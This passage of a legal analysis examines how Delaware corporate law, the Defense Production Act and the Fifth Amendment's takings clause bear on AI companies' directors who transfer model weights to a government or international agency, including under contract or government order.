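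In February 2024 Laster ruled that these requirements violated section 141(a), because together they covered almost everything a board does. He distinguished them from commercial terms, such as a loan agreement's restriction on dividends. Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the DGCL. The new section lets a company give current or prospective stockholders contractual rights of this kind, including a right to approve the company's actions, in return for some consideration.

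The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling on January 20, 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026), the court held that the terms were at most voidable, because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter, and that the stockholder had missed the three-year deadline by suing nine years after the signing. The court did not decide whether the terms were valid.

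A contract to deliver a model to an agency when a defined event occurs looks commercial, so it should bind later boards. A contract that let the agency veto every new release would look more like control of the company. Section 122(18) might now allow such a contract, but only if the agency was a current or prospective stockholder, which it could become by buying a share. The section does not release directors from their fiduciary duties when they sign the contract or act under it.

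The time limit on stockholder suits helps a company that commits early. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that stockholders would have three years from the signing to challenge a Windfall Clause, and the Supreme Court's reasoning supports them, because it held that carrying out a contract does not restart that period. Stockholders may still challenge how a company uses an old agreement in particular circumstances. If the directors could choose whether to deliver the weights, a stockholder could sue over that choice years after the signing.

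O'Keefe and his co-authors also doubt that a court would stop a company from performing a valid contract, because an injunction would take away the rights of an innocent recipient. In a 2012 case about the pipeline company El Paso, the Court of Chancery thought the stockholders would probably win but refused to rewrite a merger agreement to the buyer's disadvantage. A court would not be as sympathetic to an agency that knew the directors were breaching their duties.

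Directors may want a contract to include an exception known as a fiduciary out. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, approved a settlement that added one to an agreement giving an insurance company's founders approval rights. The board can now act without the founders' consent if it reasonably determines that its duties require it. A similar term in a technology contract would protect the directors, but it would let them refuse to transfer the model just when it had become valuable. An agency that paid for an option should therefore resist such a term.

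The *Moelis* decision may also affect gifts. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* that an act is now void, and so beyond ratification, only if the company had no lawful way to do the same thing. Since stockholders can unanimously approve a gift, a board might argue that a gift is only voidable and that a majority can ratify it. If a court agreed, minority stockholders would lose their main protection against gifts. *Moelis* was about control of a company, so directors should not rely on this argument until a court accepts it.

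### Why directors must obey the law

Directors must obey a valid law even if obeying it costs the stockholders money. In *McRitchie*, Laster explains that Delaware corporations may pursue only lawful business by lawful acts, and quotes Strine's line that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". He rejects the argument, made by some economists, that a company should break a regulation if the profit exceeds the fine, because a director who knowingly makes the company break the law is disloyal to it, no matter how profitable the violation is.

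If Congress required developers to give an agency their most capable models, a board that refused could not use fiduciary duty as a defense. The directors could still challenge the law in court, ask for a delay or negotiate the security terms. They might have a duty to consider doing so, since an invalid order would not oblige them to give up the company's property.

The balancing duty does not allow a public benefit corporation's board to ignore the government's refusal of an export licence, even if the board believes that sending model weights to a foreign laboratory would save thousands of lives. Directors who knowingly sent the weights anyway could face criminal charges as well as damages. Directors would be much safer if the law was genuinely unclear and they relied on careful legal advice.

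### What the Defense Production Act might reach

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president require companies to put orders needed for national defense ahead of other work, and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act defines materials to include products and related technical information, which might cover model weights. It defines national defense to include some help to foreign nations, such as military assistance. Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods, so a board would first need to check that the power was still in force.

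The Act fits an order for services much better than a free transfer of weights. Under the usual rules, a company may reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its normal price and terms. A developer that sells only API access could argue that it does not supply weights, although the government can sometimes override such objections. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the US Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because no statute authorized it. A president who wanted to take the weights and training methods outright, especially for an international agency, would probably need a new law.

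The Act's most useful provision for directors protects people from liability for damages for acts that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. An informal request from an official would not give directors this protection. Section 122(12) might give the company power to help, but the board would still need its own reason to do so.

### When the government must pay

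The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a government that acquired AI companies' shares might therefore have to pay for them. The amendment can also protect trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that regulators could be taking a pesticide maker's property when they disclosed its research data or used it to assess competitors' products, if the company had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality. Monsanto still had its data but had lost the right to keep others from using it, much as an AI company would after delivering a copy of its weights.

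Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed, because it knew the conditions and chose to apply for a licence anyway. Congress might use the same approach for AI by allowing companies to sell future models only if they gave an agency a copy. The Supreme Court limited this argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It required compensation for raisins that growers had to hand over, and said that permission to sell raisins, unlike permission to sell dangerous pesticides, was not a special benefit. A powerful AI model seems closer to the pesticide, but a company could object if it had built its model before the condition applied.

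Compensation normally reflects what the owner has lost, measured by market value where there is one, so the amount would depend heavily on whether the agency passed the weights to competitors. A company usually cannot stop an authorized taking just because it has not yet been paid. It might therefore have to deliver the weights first and spend years disputing the compensation.

### Version C under a government order

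The directors' position in version C, the free transfer to an international agency, changes if a government is behind it.

| What the government does | What the directors must decide | Main legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the transfer without ordering it | Whether the gift is justified | Waste or bad faith, as before |
| Validly orders it without offering payment | How to comply, and whether to seek compensation | Giving more than the order requires |
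| Validly orders it and pays a fair price | How to comply, and whether to accept the price | A dispute over the amount |
| Makes it a condition of selling future models | Whether the licence is worth the cost | A poorly informed decision |

A valid order largely removes the claim of waste, because the directors are obeying the law rather than choosing to make a gift. If the company is paid fairly, the transfer resembles version A, with a court or an official setting the price. The transfer is also closer to version B if the order covers every leading developer, since rivals have to give up their models too.

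Directors could still be sued over how they respond to the order. If it covered only the weights, they would need a separate reason for handing over the training methods too. If they had secretly lobbied for the order while believing it would harm the company, a stockholder could challenge the lobbying as bad faith. Any claim for compensation would belong to the company, so if the directors thought it was worth $50 billion and let the deadline pass because they admired the agency's work, a stockholder could sue them for giving that money away.
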